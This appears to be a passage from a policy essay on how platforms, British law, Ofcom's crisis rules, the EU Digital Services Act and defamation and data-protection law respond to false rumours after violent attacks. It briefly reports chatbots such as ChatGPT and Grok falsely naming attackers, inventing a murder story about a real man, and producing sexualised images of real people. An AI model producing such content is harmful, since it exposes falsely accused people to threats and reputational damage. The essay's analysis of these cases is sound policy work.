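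X has rules of this kind. It does not pay users for posts that carry a Community Note, but notes are rare and slow to appear, so the penalty is too. In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, X announced that anyone who posted an AI-made video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it was AI-made would lose their share of its revenue for 90 days. That rule does not cover a false name posted as text. Three of the six prominent accounts that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had linked to the Southport falsehoods could still sell subscriptions a year later.

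People who post out of ideology or because they believe a rumour would carry on without payment. But nobody has a right to be paid for a post, so losing the money is a much milder penalty than removal. Appeals would still matter for journalists who live on this income. The measure would affect chatbots only indirectly, by leaving fewer junk pages for them to find.

### Blocking social media

Governments sometimes try to stop a rumour by blocking social media for everyone. Sri Lanka did so during the Kandy riots in 2018 and again after the Easter bombings of April 2019, in which Islamist suicide bombers killed more than 250 people. It imposed another block when anti-Muslim riots broke out that May, but mobs kept attacking homes and shops and killed a Muslim man after the block began. Many Sri Lankans also got around the blocks with VPNs, which disguise where a user is connecting from.

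In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), a study of internet shutdowns in India, Jan Rydzak found that violence at protests tended to increase more with each day of a shutdown than it did when people stayed online. He attributes this to peaceful protest needing more coordination than rioting. A shutdown also hides official denials and stops people from learning that their relatives are safe.

Müller and Schwarz's German results seem to conflict with Rydzak's Indian ones, since outages in Germany weakened the link between anti-refugee posts and attacks. But the German outages were accidental, whereas Indian officials order shutdowns where they already expect trouble, so some of the extra violence in India might have happened anyway. Individuals or small groups also carried out most of the German attacks, while Rydzak studied crowds that had already formed. A block might therefore prevent some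 attacks by people who are still at home but do little to stop a riot in progress. That possibility is far too uncertain to justify cutting off communication for millions of people.

Courts have begun to limit when governments can block platforms. France blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, its Pacific territory, for two weeks during riots in May 2024. In 2025, France's highest administrative court ruled that the government could block a platform in exceptional circumstances, but that this block was unlawful because it had no end date and the government had not tried milder measures first.

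Blocking X would also remove Grok's public replies. Chatbots in other apps would still work, and more people might turn to them. A complete internet shutdown would stop nearly all chatbot answers, including correct ones.

### What British law covers

#### Punishing the person who lied

Since January 2024 it has been an offence in the UK to send, without a reasonable excuse, a message the sender knows is false and intends to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to people likely to see it. Recognised news publishers are exempt. During the 2024 riots a man in Derby livestreamed himself on TikTok pretending to run from a violent mob, and a court jailed him for three months.

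The offence is deliberately narrow and does not cover people who believe what they post. Otherwise, people could go to prison for an honest mistake, and witnesses to an attack might be afraid to say what they saw. The man who wrote the first LinkedIn post about Southport said he had believed it. If so, he would be innocent of this crime, however much damage the post did. Critics still object to courts deciding what is true and to the law counting psychological harm. Prosecution also comes too late to stop a riot, although it may deter future forgers.

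People who call for violence face charges under older laws, with heavier penalties. Lucy Connolly, a childminder, reacted to the Southport murders with a post on X that called for mass deportation and said that, for all she cared, people could set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers. She deleted it within hours, pleaded guilty to stirring up racial hatred and received 31 months in prison. Her supporters think that punishment is outrageous for a post. The counterargument is that a crowd tried to burn such a hotel within a week. One can also think that the law was right to treat the post as a crime but that the sentence was too long.

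Only a person who knows that a message is false can commit the false-communications offence, so a chatbot cannot. A user who knowingly spreads a chatbot's error could be guilty, but the company that runs the chatbot almost certainly would not be.

#### Ofcom's crisis rules

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and to protect children, but most false claims about an attack are legal. According to Full Fact's *An Urgent Call for Action* (2025), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the Act "was not designed to tackle misinformation" and would have made little difference in 2024 even if fully in force.

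Ofcom, which enforces the Act, has since added rules for emergencies. Its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an exceptional event that seriously endangers the public and is linked to a surge in illegal posts or posts harmful to children. A local riot can qualify. Large platforms with at least a medium risk of harms such as terrorism, hate or threats should have a written plan, watch for warning signs and send in a trained team when a crisis begins. Smaller platforms should do the same where the risk is high. The large ones should also open a direct line for the police. After the crisis, or after 90 days if it is still going on, each platform should review what it did.

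The plans are cheap. Ofcom's estimates add up to about £14,000 to £47,000 for a large platform that prepares a plan and goes through one crisis, and £2,400 to £8,200 for a small one.

The new rules were slow to arrive, however. Ofcom began work in October 2024 (*Crisis response protocol criteria and internal assessment methodology*) and published its decision on June 9, 2026, the day the Belfast riots began. The next day it had to remind platforms of their existing duties on hateful content (Cooper, 2026, *After Belfast riots, UK reminds social platforms they're obligated to remove hateful*). The changes then went before Parliament for 40 days. The old versions of the two codes expired on November 2, 2026 (Ofcom, *Online safety regulatory documents*), so the new rules appear to have taken effect the next day.

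Under these rules, a platform could act quickly on a post urging people to burn a mosque. It would have no duty to act on posts spreading the false name "Ali-Al-Shakati", because sharing a false name is not normally illegal. Several organisations asked Ofcom to include misinformation in the rules, but it replied that the Act does not allow it to cover lawful material.

Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation feared that the government would use a crisis to silence critics. The rules don't give ministers or Ofcom the power to declare a crisis, and each platform decides for itself whether there is one. Ministers can have Ofcom require a platform to state publicly what it is doing about a threat, and the platform should take that requirement into account in its decision. Ofcom accepts that a platform acting in a hurry may remove lawful posts, including journalism and political speech. It considers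 the higher risk of such mistakes proportionate because crises are rare and dangerous.

That argument is fair only if people can later see how many mistakes there were. Platforms do not have to publish their reviews, and they have to send them to Ofcom only if it asks. The public inquiry into the Southport murders will not help either, because its terms of reference do not mention the riots, as Rimi points out in *Extend Southport inquiry to cover riots, say Muslim leaders*. Ofcom should at least publish the number of posts that platforms removed and later restored.

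Ofcom cannot force a platform to act within hours. It can ask a court to restrict a service that breaks the law, but Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, admits in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that this is not a fast process. He suggests a new power to order temporary action in urgent cases, with safeguards. This power would be more useful during a riot than any plan prepared in advance, but also much easier to abuse. It should therefore cover only illegal content, and a court should review each order within days.

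The crisis rules mostly don't cover chatbots. They apply to services where users share content with each other, so they can cover Grok's public replies on X but not an ordinary private conversation with a chatbot. Ofcom has said that a chatbot that searches the web can count as a search service under the Act, but it left search services out of the crisis rules because it lacked evidence that they make crises worse. In February 2026 the government announced plans to put all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would still not cover a wrong but lawful answer about who carried out an attack.

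Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) recommends requiring AI companies to have crisis plans and to make sources and uncertainty clear in their chatbots' answers. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, 66% of British adults thought the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation. A duty to disclose uncertainty restricts speech less than a ban on particular answers would, because no official has to decide which account of an attack is true.

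### What European law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than British law. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create for public security and civic debate, even where the content is legal. If they fail, the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

The Act also gives the Commission an emergency power, which it can use if a board of national regulators recommends it. When extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health in the EU or a significant part of it, the Commission can require the largest services to assess how they are contributing to the threat and to take proportionate measures, which each company chooses for itself. The order lasts up to three months and can be extended once by up to three more.

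This power suits a war or a pandemic better than a stabbing. The violence in Torre Pacheco affected one town and ended within days, so it would hardly have met the threshold, and the procedure would have taken longer than the riots. The general duty to reduce risks is more useful because it applies before an attack. Civil liberties groups worry that vague terms such as "civic discourse" will push companies to remove lawful opinions to be safe. That risk is real, but companies can also meet the duty by changing how their services work, such as by no longer recommending unconfirmed names.

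European law can apply to chatbots. Because Grok is part of X, X has to include it in its risk assessments. In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed Grok's risks properly. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold for a very large search engine. If the Commission designates it as one, OpenAI will have to consider the risks of what ChatGPT tells people in private after an attack.

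### Rights of the person falsely accused

Data protection law already covers answers that a chatbot gives to a single user, because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate. In 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, mixed with true details about his family and home town. OpenAI usually defends itself by saying that it warns users about mistakes, but noyb argues that a disclaimer does not make false data lawful.

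Someone a chatbot falsely calls a killer could also sue for defamation. In England they would have to show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if only one user saw the answer and easier if thousands did. In the US state of Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. He lost in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim.

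Both remedies are weak during an attack because the accused man has to know what the chatbot said about him, and he may find out only when strangers start to threaten him. But the prospect of damages gives a company a reason to make its chatbot withhold the name in the first place. A law that protects one identifiable person from a false accusation of murder also leaves everyone free to argue about immigration, religion or the police.
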